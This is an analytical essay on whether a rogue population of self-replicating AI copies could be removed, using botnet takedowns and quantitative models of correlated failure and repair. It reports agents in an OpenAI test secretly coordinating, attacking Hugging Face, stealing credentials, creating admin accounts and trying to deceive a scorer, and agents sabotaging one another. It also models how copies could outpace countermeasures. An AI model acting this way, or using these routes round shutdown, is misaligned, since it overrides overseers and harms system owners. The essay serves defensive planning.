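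People were still building on Mirai ten years later. In August 2026, Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies*, described a new botnet based on Mirai's framework. The same month, Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites from attack, blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai.

Because Mirai's code was published, its design survived even when particular botnets disappeared. Model weights that anyone can download could protect a rogue AI population in the same way. The comparison is limited because, as Bailey points out in Bonifacic's article, adapting Mirai to a new kind of chip required human work. An AI system might automate that work, although he doesn't think Anthropic's recent tests showed this convincingly.

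### Kimwolf and the failure of repeated takedowns

Removing one botnet can make room for another, because botnets compete for the same vulnerable devices. In August 2025 authorities seized the servers of Rapper Bot, a botnet that predated Kimwolf, and arrested its alleged leader. Chris Formosa, a security engineer at the network company Lumen, told CyberScoop that the takedown helped Kimwolf and its parent botnet, Aisuru, reach full strength (*Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*).

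By mid-October the Kimwolf botnet had infected about 800,000 devices. Lumen began blocking its command servers that month, but the operators restored service within hours, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. Lumen went on to block more than 550 servers linked to Kimwolf and Aisuru, but Kimwolf still grew to more than 2 million devices, mostly unofficial Android TV boxes.

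The security company Synthient then targeted Kimwolf's method of spreading. On 2 January 2026 it disclosed the weakness that let the botnet reach devices inside home networks. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that several other botnets had since copied the method.

The largest reported loss was self-inflicted. In February, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quoted Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, as saying that a beginner's mistake by the operators had cost Kimwolf more than 600,000 machines. He thought they were experimenting on the live botnet after alienating some of their more competent developers. If Kimwolf still had about 2 million machines, it lost roughly 30% of them at once. Central coordination exposes a botnet to faulty orders like this one, which did more visible harm than months of blocking servers.

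On 19 March, American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. Together, the four botnets had infected more than 3 million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operation targeted the botnets' communications, and prosecutors did not claim to have cleaned the devices. Canadian police arrested an alleged Kimwolf operator in May (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026).

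Yet a newer version of Kimwolf had been running since February. In August, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that its operators had moved its command system beyond the reach of the domain registrars that investigators normally rely on. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* notes that the makers could be the original operators or someone using the botnet's name, so the population that police disrupted in March may not be the one that continued. How much of Kimwolf recovered is also unknown, because there is no count of the new version's devices.

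Attack statistics don't clearly show what effect the seizures had. Cloudflare (2026) blocked about 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, which began less than two weeks after the seizures. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter. Cloudflare suggests that the seizures may have caused the fall, but if so, they took effect only after a sixfold increase. The figures are also poor evidence of population size, since attackers can use other people's servers to magnify the traffic from a few bots.

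### Central and peer-to-peer channels

These cases suggest that a central command server is easy to disable but also easy to replace. Kimwolf's operators replaced theirs within hours. Replacement is much harder if defenders control how bots find a new server, as the Conficker Working Group did for most infected machines.

A botnet controlled through a peer-to-peer channel does not depend on one server, which makes a takeover harder to organise. Gameover Zeus operated for nearly three years before the operation against it succeeded, and that operation reached almost every active machine. Peer-to-peer control can therefore make takeovers less frequent without reducing the share of machines lost in each one.

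A coordinator could add a backup channel, but a channel that works for a small population may fail when a large one suddenly needs it. Kimwolf's operators tried to connect about 700,000 bots to I2P, an anonymity network, and overwhelmed it. The network normally had only 15,000 to 20,000 devices online, according to its founder.

Two command channels give a botnet limited protection if the bots accept the same orders through either, because an attacker who can issue convincing orders needs only one. The second channel still helps against a defender who only wants to cut the bots off, since both channels would have to fail.

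A real AI botnet may depend more on command channels than one would expect of self-replicating models. Bailey expects it to install a small coordination program on each device rather than a complete copy of the AI system. The program would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Only the machines running the AI would then count as copies, as with the Toronto worm.

### Malware with a borrowed model

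Some malware already relies on a commercial AI model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* describes a botnet advertised for sale in August 2026. One feature uses Grok, xAI's model, to assess each infected computer and choose from a preset list of ways to stay on it.

Programs reach commercial models through access keys, which identify an account and which the company can revoke. If every bot used the same key, revoking it would cut them all off from the model. If they used many stolen keys, the company would have to find and revoke each one, or recognise the bots' requests by some other shared feature.

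Revoking access to the model might not remove x47.c, because its seller describes local fallbacks for when calls fail. The bots would still be installed but would lose some ability to adapt, whereas the OpenClaw-style agents discussed earlier cannot reason at all without an outside model.

This is weak evidence. Qrator Research Labs, which found the botnet, worked from advertisements, documentation, screenshots and messages from the seller. It did not show that the AI feature works, and it reported no case of a company revoking the access the bots rely on.

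### What these cases imply for the risk of total loss

Conficker, Gameover Zeus, Emotet and Kimwolf ran for a total of about 120 months before defenders took control of most of their command channels. Four losses in 120 months is a rate of about 3% a month. Defenders also removed most of the software in only one case, Emotet, which gives a rate of about 0.8% a month. These are original calculations from very few cases, and both rates are probably too high because successful takedowns attract attention. Adding ten other botnets that each ran undisturbed for three years would reduce the rates to 0.8% and 0.2%.

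The higher rate is the better guide if losing the command channel would disable the copies, and the lower rate is better if they could keep running and repair the channel later. In the earlier comparison with three independent copies, coordination was worthwhile only if the risk of total loss was below 0.8% a month, so even this rough distinction could change whether coordination is worthwhile.

The number of machines is uncertain too. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* puts Kimwolf at more than 1 million devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* puts it at more than 1.8 million, and Synthient at more than 2 million. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, gives a range of 1 million to 4 million for Kimwolf and Aisuru together.

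Researchers often have to estimate infections by counting internet addresses, but one machine may use many. Conficker's sinkhole recorded 223 million addresses in 2009, far more than the number of infected computers. In Germany, a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while in the Netherlands it could keep one for months. Asghari and colleagues reduced this problem by counting addresses over single hours and comparing trends within each country. The police figures rarely come with this much detail about how they were counted.

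Human operators are the biggest difference between botnets and a rogue AI population. No command sent to the infected machines could remove the people who rebuilt Emotet, and those people also had money, contacts and copies of the code. A rogue AI population without human help would have to keep its money, contacts and code within its own copies or in places they could reach. Losing every copy could therefore be final, unless someone else ran the weights again.

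Most bots have no way to respond when their operators disappear. A machine infected with Conficker could keep infecting others but could not design a new command channel. A capable AI copy might design one, which would make cutting communications less decisive than it was against Cryptolocker.

AI copies would also be harder to hide. Conficker survived partly because it could run on neglected computers for years while using little of their capacity. A large model needs expensive processors and uses them heavily, so their owner has more reason to investigate. This suggests that an AI population cut off from its coordinator would shrink faster than Conficker did, though small models on cheap devices might persist more like ordinary botnets.

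### The six cases compared

In these cases, no single action both removed every infected machine and prevented the malware from returning in some form. The machine counts in the table are estimates made at different times.

| Case | What the machines shared | Main action | Infected machines before and after | What survived or returned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Code that checked one web address | A researcher registered the address | More than 200,000 before; no reliable later count | Files stayed encrypted; altered versions appeared within days | Spread largely stopped, then other people released variants |
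| Conficker, 2009 | A changing list of command addresses | A working group blocked the addresses | More than 5 million in early 2011; nearly 1 million in 2014 | The worm kept spreading until about the end of 2010 | Loss of control, with machines still infected |
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Rules for peer-to-peer communication | Authorities redirected the bots to substitute servers | 500,000 to 1 million before; 31% fewer after about six weeks | Most infections remained; the gang had new malware within six weeks | Loss of control, then a new population |
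| Emotet, 2021 | Servers that could update every bot | Police sent an uninstall order | About 1 million received the order; no exact count afterwards | Other malware remained; Emotet returned about seven months after the order | Near-total removal, then regrowth |
| Mirai, from 2016 | Code and reliance on weak passwords | No single action against all versions | Peak of about 600,000; no count covers all descendants | Published code, still in use in 2026 | Repeated regrowth by different operators |
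| Kimwolf, 2026 | Command servers | Authorities seized servers and domains | Between 1 million and more than 2 million before; no reliable later count | A newer version, already active a month before the seizure | Loss of control over older versions, while another continued |

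## How far copies of one model act and fail alike

Police could remove Emotet with one order because every bot handled it identically. Copies of an AI model may be less uniform, since each decides what to do based on its own situation. Their shared weights are therefore not enough to determine how strongly their fates are correlated.

### Why identical weights do not mean identical behaviour

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same prompt can therefore give different answers. Small differences tend to grow because each word becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what comes next. Copies also differ in their context (the instructions and documents they are given), any notes kept from earlier work, and the tools they can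 use.

Whether these differences stop copies from failing together depends on the kind of failure. Suppose every copy faces the same situation, and let P be the chance that any one of them fails in it. If only random sampling separates the copies, all the correlation between them comes from differences in P between one situation and the next:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(P)}{p\,(1-p)},$$

where p is the average of P. Let p be 10%. If every situation gives each copy a 10% chance of failing, r is 0. If one situation in ten defeats every copy and the others defeat none, r is 1. The weights could be identical in both cases. Random sampling separates copies when the model handles a situation inconsistently, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

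### The effective number of copies

Statisticians often summarise correlation as an *effective number* of independent units. If n copies have an average pairwise correlation of r, the average of their outcomes varies as much as it would for

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent copies. The denominator is the factor by which correlation raised the variance of monthly losses in the opening example. For 1,000 copies with r at 0.1, the effective number is about 10. More copies would hardly change this, because the effective number cannot rise above 1/r. A million copies with the same correlation would also count as about 10.

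However, such a population doesn't necessarily have the same chance of dying out as ten independent copies, because the effective number describes only the variance of the average. The table compares three imaginary populations of 1,000 copies. In each, a copy has a 10% chance of failing in a given month, and the effective number is about 10.

| How the failures are linked | Standard deviation of monthly losses | Chance of losing all 1,000 in one month |
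|---|---|---|
| One event can remove every copy; other failures are separate | 95 | 1.1% |
| Ten independent groups of 100, each of which fails as a unit | 95 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Each copy's risk is 19.5% in half of all months and 0.5% in the rest | 95 | effectively 0 |

A measured correlation of 0.1 could therefore mean either a serious risk of extinction or almost none. The difference depends on how often nearly all the copies fail at once, and a test of ordinary size might never include such an event.

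### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of agents behaving alike. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same time. They could have given their branches of the code almost any name, but 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random would have matched at least 35% of the time (an original calculation). But their contexts were nearly the same because they had only just started. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, though still less than people would.

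The agents sometimes made similar choices even when they could communicate. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a self-hosting compiler, a program that can translate its own source code. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

Sometimes agents fail because they all do the same thing. In another test, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Copies in a rogue population could likewise exhaust a cheap source of computing power if they all turned to it, without any action by defenders. A coordinator could ration access. Anthropic suggests a central forum where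 agents agree on rules, but cautions that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

The same weights can also produce different results when people organise the agents differently. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Independent agents, each assigned to part of the code, found 21. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266, using about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). Roughly half of the group's finds were outside the areas that the independent agents were told to search. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed nine that the independent agents caught. The group's members had built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. This suggests that copies can come to behave differently through experience, and so make fewer of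 the same mistakes, without any change to their weights.

### Errors shared between models and spread between agents

Running a population on several models instead of one may reduce correlation less than the number of models suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models, which a mixed population would presumably want, had highly correlated errors even when they had different architectures and came from different companies.

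Some inputs also work on many models. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open-weight models comply with harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. In the most effective set-up, the strings worked more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5, but only about 2% of the time against Claude 2. These models are now several generations old, so the exact rates matter less than the gap between them, which suggests that a countermeasure that transfers from one design to another may still fail against a third design. In 2024 Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that all ran the same image-reading model and chatted in pairs. One doctored image in a single agent's memory was enough to corrupt almost all of them.

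A group of agents can also make a mistake that none of its members would make with all the facts. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but the facts that favoured the right one were split among them. A single agent with all the information almost always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running other models managed only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. In most of those groups, discussion did not bring out the facts that would have corrected the shared error.

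Models also differed in how easily false information misled them. In a test where one of four sources sometimes lied, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A defender's false report might therefore mislead most copies of one model but few copies of another.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on how a large group of agents behaves outside a designed experiment comes from July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test it was using to measure whether its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that from 8 July they left messages for one another in an internal service meant for installing software.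 By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) took part in the attack. But METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined. The lower figure may therefore reflect which agents were present more than which refused. Restraint was rare, though METR found one agent that declined outright because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another that avoided tampering with Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials.

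The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched. Whether an agent joined depended heavily on its circumstances. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join. Agents running the same model thus behaved very differently when their tasks differed, but almost uniformly once they were reading the same messages.

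The formula for r gives a rough measure of that uniformity. According to METR, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems. If situations where each agent had a 20% chance of joining were as common as those where it had a 90% chance, r would be about 0.5, and the 533 agents would have an effective number of about two. This is only an illustration, since a single incident cannot show how often each situation would arise.

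Direct orders seem to explain only part of the response. METR had AI agents classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. They found an interest in the scoring system in 97 cases, but a direct assignment or division of labour in only 25. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. One agent did give some central direction on the board. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it, but it wasn't a main coordinator of the attack. Most agents may have joined because they shared a goal and heard news of a breakthrough.

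### One mistaken belief and many warnings

The agents on the board also shared a mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answer to any task, but they didn't submit it. They had read the paper describing the test and expected an automated scorer to examine their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this scorer. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed straight away.

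However, warnings on the board sometimes stopped one agent's failure from spreading to the others. Early in the incident, an agent went silent after volunteering for an experiment that might crash its machine, and others warned the whole board not to repeat the experiment. On the evening of 9 July, another agent told volunteers to stop a different experiment after several of them had stopped posting. Seven agents had gone down in the preceding five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours, although METR could not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

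Without the board, agents might not have taken these risks, since some were trying to help others rather than complete their own tasks. But with the board, hundreds of agents could learn what to avoid from a few losses. A coordinated rogue population could explore dangerous options the same way and limit its losses, provided it didn't try them everywhere at once.

The agents were also alike in what they failed to do. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for attempts to alert a human to the attack or to other agents' misconduct. It found between three and six agents that considered doing so and none that tried. If the agents had decided independently, each one's chance of raising the alarm would be below about 0.23% with 95% confidence, but they did not, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, a defender could not safely assume that a large enough population would include an agent that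 would raise the alarm.

### How the activity ended

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time. By early that day, all 11 agents that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. METR doesn't know why the agents stopped, but its investigators think an external process probably killed them, because so many stopped together and none had been discussing an approaching limit on their computing budgets. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, after activity on the board had fallen considerably.

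OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. Its staff then stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI says that by 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. They later found one more saved version of the model in use and shut it down on 29 July.

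The agents had taken on different roles and worked on different tasks, but they all ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop all of them. They were not a rogue population in the sense used here, because OpenAI had launched them and neither investigation describes them as adding new copies of themselves. Defenders could not rely on one company to stop a population spread over many owners' machines.

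Similarity between agents also helped the group's behaviour return after an interruption. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI had replaced the internal software service and erased an earlier message board. New tests started the next day, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up two new boards, apparently independently. OpenAI notes that the research model had been in training while agents were using the earlier board, and believes that training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels. New agents could therefore inherit a way of coordinating through the weights, without ever receiving a message from the old ones.

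On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. That model had separate post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A defence that works only against the original model would not stop such successors.

### Copies that sabotaged one another

Copies of one model can end up working against each other. In its August 2026 test, Anthropic asked three agents running the same model to convert a Python program on a shared machine, each into a different language. None of the agents initially knew that the others existed. The investigators ran 120 of these episodes with each model and watched each episode for four hours.

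The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, set up scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and sometimes disguised their work as another agent's. In many runs one agent won by locking the others out. Outcomes depended heavily on the model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, although some first locked out their rivals and then undid the lockout. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

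The agents in these fights behaved alike, but one agent's success meant that the others failed. If exactly one of three copies keeps its access, and each is equally likely to be that one, the correlation between any two copies' outcomes is −0.5 and the number of winners never varies.

The test shows that shared weights are not enough for copies of one model to recognise one another as allies, but not that copies would usually fight, because Anthropic built the conflict into the agents' instructions. Independent copies in a rogue population might compete for the same machine and remove each other from it. A common plan could prevent that waste, a benefit of coordination unrelated to chance or defenders.

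### Acting alike and being vulnerable alike

Evidence that copies tend to make the same choices (*correlated behaviour*) is weak evidence that the same countermeasure tends to stop them (*correlated vulnerability*), and vice versa. For example, the game-building agents that chose the same branch name could have been running on 30 separately owned machines, with no way to shut them all down at once. The agents in the Hugging Face incident divided the work among themselves, but they all depended on one company's computers.

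Acting alike is most closely tied to failing alike when a countermeasure targets a shared plan, because it works by exploiting the copies' predictable choices. Similar choices matter much less when a countermeasure revokes a cloud account or repairs a software flaw, since copies that behave completely differently may still rely on the same account or flaw.

A shared channel creates a vulnerability of its own. The agents had no reliable way to tell who had written a message on their board, and on 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages digitally. METR counted at least 19 agents that published the keys needed to check signatures, and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. But it also found that one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A forged order could have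 exploited that trust even among agents with quite different tasks.

To measure correlated vulnerability, researchers would need to apply the same countermeasure to many copies that differ realistically in context, tools and hosting, and record how often it stops all of them. An average success rate would not show this. In the earlier example, a countermeasure with an independent 95% chance of reaching each of 100 copies almost never removed them all. One that works on every copy in 95% of situations and on none in the rest has the same average success rate, but it removes all the copies 95% of the time.

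## Whether defenders can reach every copy before the population is repaired

To use a countermeasure that would work on every copy, defenders have to find the copies or their shared weakness, get permission to act, and reach machines that may be abroad or belong to people who never install updates. Meanwhile, the copies may find a way around the countermeasure, and a coordinated population could send that repair to every copy at once.

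### A race between rollout and repair

Suppose that common countermeasures arrive at a rate L. For each one, defenders finish the rollout at rate s, and the population finds and distributes a repair at rate r. If each side has a constant chance of finishing on any given day, the rollout finishes first with probability s/(r+s). The population then survives for a time T with probability

$$P(\text{survival})=e^{-LTs/(r+s)}.$$

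Let two countermeasures arrive each year, with a mean rollout of 10 days and a mean repair of 5 days. Then s is 0.1 a day and r is 0.2, so about one countermeasure in three succeeds. The population faces four of them on average in two years and has a 26% chance of surviving. (These rates are invented, and the calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

The other rows of the table each change one of the two times.

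| Mean rollout | Mean repair | Chance that a countermeasure succeeds | Chance of surviving two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 days | 33% | 26% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 9% | 70% |
| 10 days | 20 days | 67% | 7% |
| 1 day | 5 days | 83% | 4% |
| 30 days | 5 days | 14% | 56% |

A countermeasure's chance of success depends only on the ratio of its rollout time to the population's repair time. Cutting the rollout from 10 days to 5 helps a defender as much as lengthening the repair from 5 days to 10.

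The result also depends on how much the rollout and repair times vary. If the rollout always took exactly 10 days and the repair exactly 5, every countermeasure would fail. In an intermediate case, each side has to complete four stages in a row, with the same average total times as before. Very fast rollouts and very slow repairs are then rarer, so a countermeasure succeeds only 17% of the time and the population has a 50% chance of lasting two years.

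Debating a countermeasure in public can also give the population a head start on its repair. If the debate lasts ten days and the population begins work on a repair when it starts, the defenders' chance of success drops from 33% to 4.5%. Preparing in private would avoid this, but it limits how many organisations can help.

Repair time depends on what the countermeasure attacks. Copies that lose one source of income need only a new plan, whereas a flaw in the model's weights may be much harder to fix. Michael Bailey, who studies botnets at Georgia Tech, told Bonifacic that some worms can change their own behaviour, but that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. Anthropic's experiments didn't attempt retraining. Repair can be practically impossible once defenders control the command channel, which is why police could wait three months between seizing Emotet's servers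 and removing the malware.

### What a shared repair is worth

Suppose 100 copies search separately for a repair, and each would need 500 days on average to find one. The first discovery then comes after five days on average, as in the original example. Suppose also that the countermeasure hits all unrepaired copies simultaneously when the rollout finishes.

The first copy to discover a repair saves all 100 copies if they share a command channel, but only itself if they don't. In both cases there is a one in three chance that the countermeasure hits before any copy has a repair, so the channel changes how many copies survive the attack but not the chance that any do. The isolated population has an average of only two repaired copies when the countermeasure hits, and a remnant that small could easily die out by chance. With the growth margin of 0.1 and variance of 2 used earlier, an isolated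 population would eventually die out after about 83% of such countermeasures, compared with 33% for a connected one.

This is a large benefit, but defenders can also take over the channel. At two ordinary countermeasures a year, the benefit would disappear if the channel added about one fatal takeover a year. The four botnets counted earlier lost most of their command channels at a rate of about 0.4 a year, and at that rate the channel would still be worth having. This comparison is weak because it combines invented rates with a handful of cases.

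### When many organisations have to act

The analysis so far has treated the rollout of a countermeasure as a single event. In practice, it may need action from many cloud companies, internet providers and governments, each with its own lawyers and priorities.

Suppose m organisations each control an equal share of the copies and each takes 10 days on average to act, independently of the others. The population still needs 5 days on average for a repair, which protects whatever copies remain. The chance that every organisation acts in time is

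$$\frac{2}{(m+1)(m+2)}.$$

A single organisation has a one in three chance of removing every copy before the population is repaired. The chance falls to 10% if the work is divided among three organisations and 1.5% if it is divided among ten. If 1,000 owners each have to clean their own machine, it is about two in a million. The average share of copies removed before the repair is one third in every case, so dividing the work among more organisations makes total loss very unlikely without changing the average loss. Making the copies' failures independent has the same effect.

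Preparation can recover most of what defenders lose this way. If ten organisations had agreed in advance what to do and each acted within a day on average, they would all finish in time in 57% of cases. They could do better still by acting at an agreed moment, as authorities in more than ten countries did against Gameover Zeus. Their separate rollouts would then work as a single one, although one country that refuses to take part can still leave the population with a refuge.

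### When 5% of the copies remain

A countermeasure that reaches 95% of a population of 1,000 leaves 50 copies. They have to double about 4.3 times to get back to 1,000.

| Share removed | Copies left | Doublings needed to recover | Chance that the remainder dies out by bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 3.3 | 0.005% |
| 95% | 50 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 10 | 6.6 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10 | 90% |

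The last column again uses a growth margin of 0.1 and a variance of 2. Raising coverage from 95% to 99% delays recovery by only about two doublings but makes extinction far more likely, so the last few percent matter much more to a defender than you would expect from the recovery time alone.

The doubling time is uncertain. Anthropic expects a replicator on cheap devices to be slow, "with a doubling time of days", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). At three days per doubling, 50 copies would grow back to 1,000 in 13 days, and at a week per doubling they would take 30. The Toronto worm reached about 20 machines in seven days, which is roughly the same twentyfold growth. But its test network had no antivirus software or firewall, according to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*,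 and many of the infected machines depended on others to run the model. Regrowth after a real countermeasure would probably be slower, because defenders would be alert and would have fixed some of the easiest vulnerabilities.

Defenders can repeat the countermeasure before the population recovers. If each round removes 95% of the copies, the population shrinks as long as it doubles fewer than 4.3 times between rounds, so a monthly round would just about contain a population that doubled every week. This works only if chance decides which copies each round misses. If the survivors all run in a country that refused to cooperate, the second round will miss them too.

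The 50 copies might also decline without further action by defenders if they are below the critical population size. That size is 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, so defenders would only have to remove 54% of the 1,000 copies to reverse the population's growth. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, the remaining 50 would shrink by about 6% a period at first, then faster, and would take roughly 33 periods to fall to one.

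A population that relies on cooperation to grow is therefore much easier to defeat by partial removal than one whose copies replicate independently, which has no such threshold. However, the survivors might keep tools and discoveries the larger population produced. They could then replicate more successfully than a new group of 50, so the threshold calculated for new groups would be too high for them.

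### How quickly defences reach real machines

Nobody has measured how quickly a countermeasure would reach rogue AI copies, so the best guide is how slowly people have patched and disinfected computers in the past. A WannaCry variant stopped production at TSMC about 17 months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. At the rate Conficker infections declined in the median country, removing 95% of them would take about six and a half years.

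These cases probably understate how quickly governments would respond to a rogue AI, since they would treat a growing AI population as more urgent than an old worm. But urgency alone wouldn't be enough to update a television box that its manufacturer no longer supports.

Internet providers can act without waiting for a device's owner. Anthropic suggests that they limit infected customers to a short list of safe websites, much as some did with Mirai. Perhaps hundreds of companies would then have to act, instead of millions of households. Cutting off a device wouldn't delete the copy on it, but a copy that can't communicate can't spread or receive a repair. Bonifacic also reports that Anthropic points to British law, which now bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. Such a rule reduces the number of machines a population can take over, so it helps most if governments adopt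 it well before an outbreak.

If a developer built a countermeasure into a model, every copy would carry it from the start, but such countermeasures currently look unreliable for models with public weights. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Bonifacic that there is "nothing robust so far" that would stop such a model from acting as a worm. Working with the non-profit FAR.AI, EquiStamp found that almost any published way of removing a model's safeguards worked.

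Finding the copies may take longer than stopping them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs to establish this, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic could search records of its own tests, but defenders looking for copies on other people's machines would have no complete set of records and might not know how many copies there were.

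### RAND's three options for a catastrophe

If ordinary methods failed against a population spread around the world, governments might consider drastic ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines three of them. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and with worldwide effect. He considered only a rogue AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

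| Option | Main doubts about whether it would work | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonations in space, to damage electronics on the ground | Buildings would shield much of the equipment, and a global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations | Massive harm to power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | It depends on many organisations abroad, and might not stop a very capable AI from communicating | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services |
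| Specialised AI tools that remove the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power | Nobody has built them, and tools strong enough to win might be hard to control | Less direct damage, but the tools could become a second problem |

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be a reliable solution. He considers the AI tools more promising than the others, partly because defenders could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scrounge for computing power. But like the rogue population, the tools could all be exposed to a single countermeasure. An off switch built into every tool would let people remove the tools after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it first. In an interview for Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he said that people often propose "wild options" without considering whether they would work or create as many problems as they solved.

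An internet shutdown would contain the rogue AI but not remove it, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet. In the race model, a shutdown that made both the countermeasure's rollout and the population's repair ten times slower would leave the chance of success at one in three. A shutdown would improve the odds only if it slowed the repair more than the rollout, for instance because defenders already had staff and instructions in place at the main data centres.

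Containment could be more effective against a population that needs to cooperate. If an internet shutdown divided 1,000 copies into ten isolated groups of 100, every group would be below the threshold of 463 in Crawley and Tanaka's example and would shrink by about 4% a period. But the shutdown would have to last until the groups died out, and society would be without the internet throughout.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to a narrow set of cases. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and says these are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. A population of 50 copies in three known data centres wouldn't require any of his three options. His case for planning ahead is stronger than his case against any particular option, because international action becomes much more practical if governments have already agreed on it.

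Exercises suggest that governments might also lose time working out who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that current capabilities were insufficient and that the attack had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

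The exercise's participants judged only a scenario that began after the agents had spread widely, so the exercise is better evidence about delay than about whether removal is possible. If attributing an attack takes two weeks and a repair takes 5 days on average, a population that knows what countermeasure is coming has a 94% chance of having a repair before the rollout begins.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends containment measures that governments can use quickly and adapt, along with cooperation across industries and countries. It also urges governments to help protect model weights. Protecting weights would make it harder to restart a population after defenders had removed every copy, although it can't help with weights that are already public.

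### The dispute over whether anyone could shut it down

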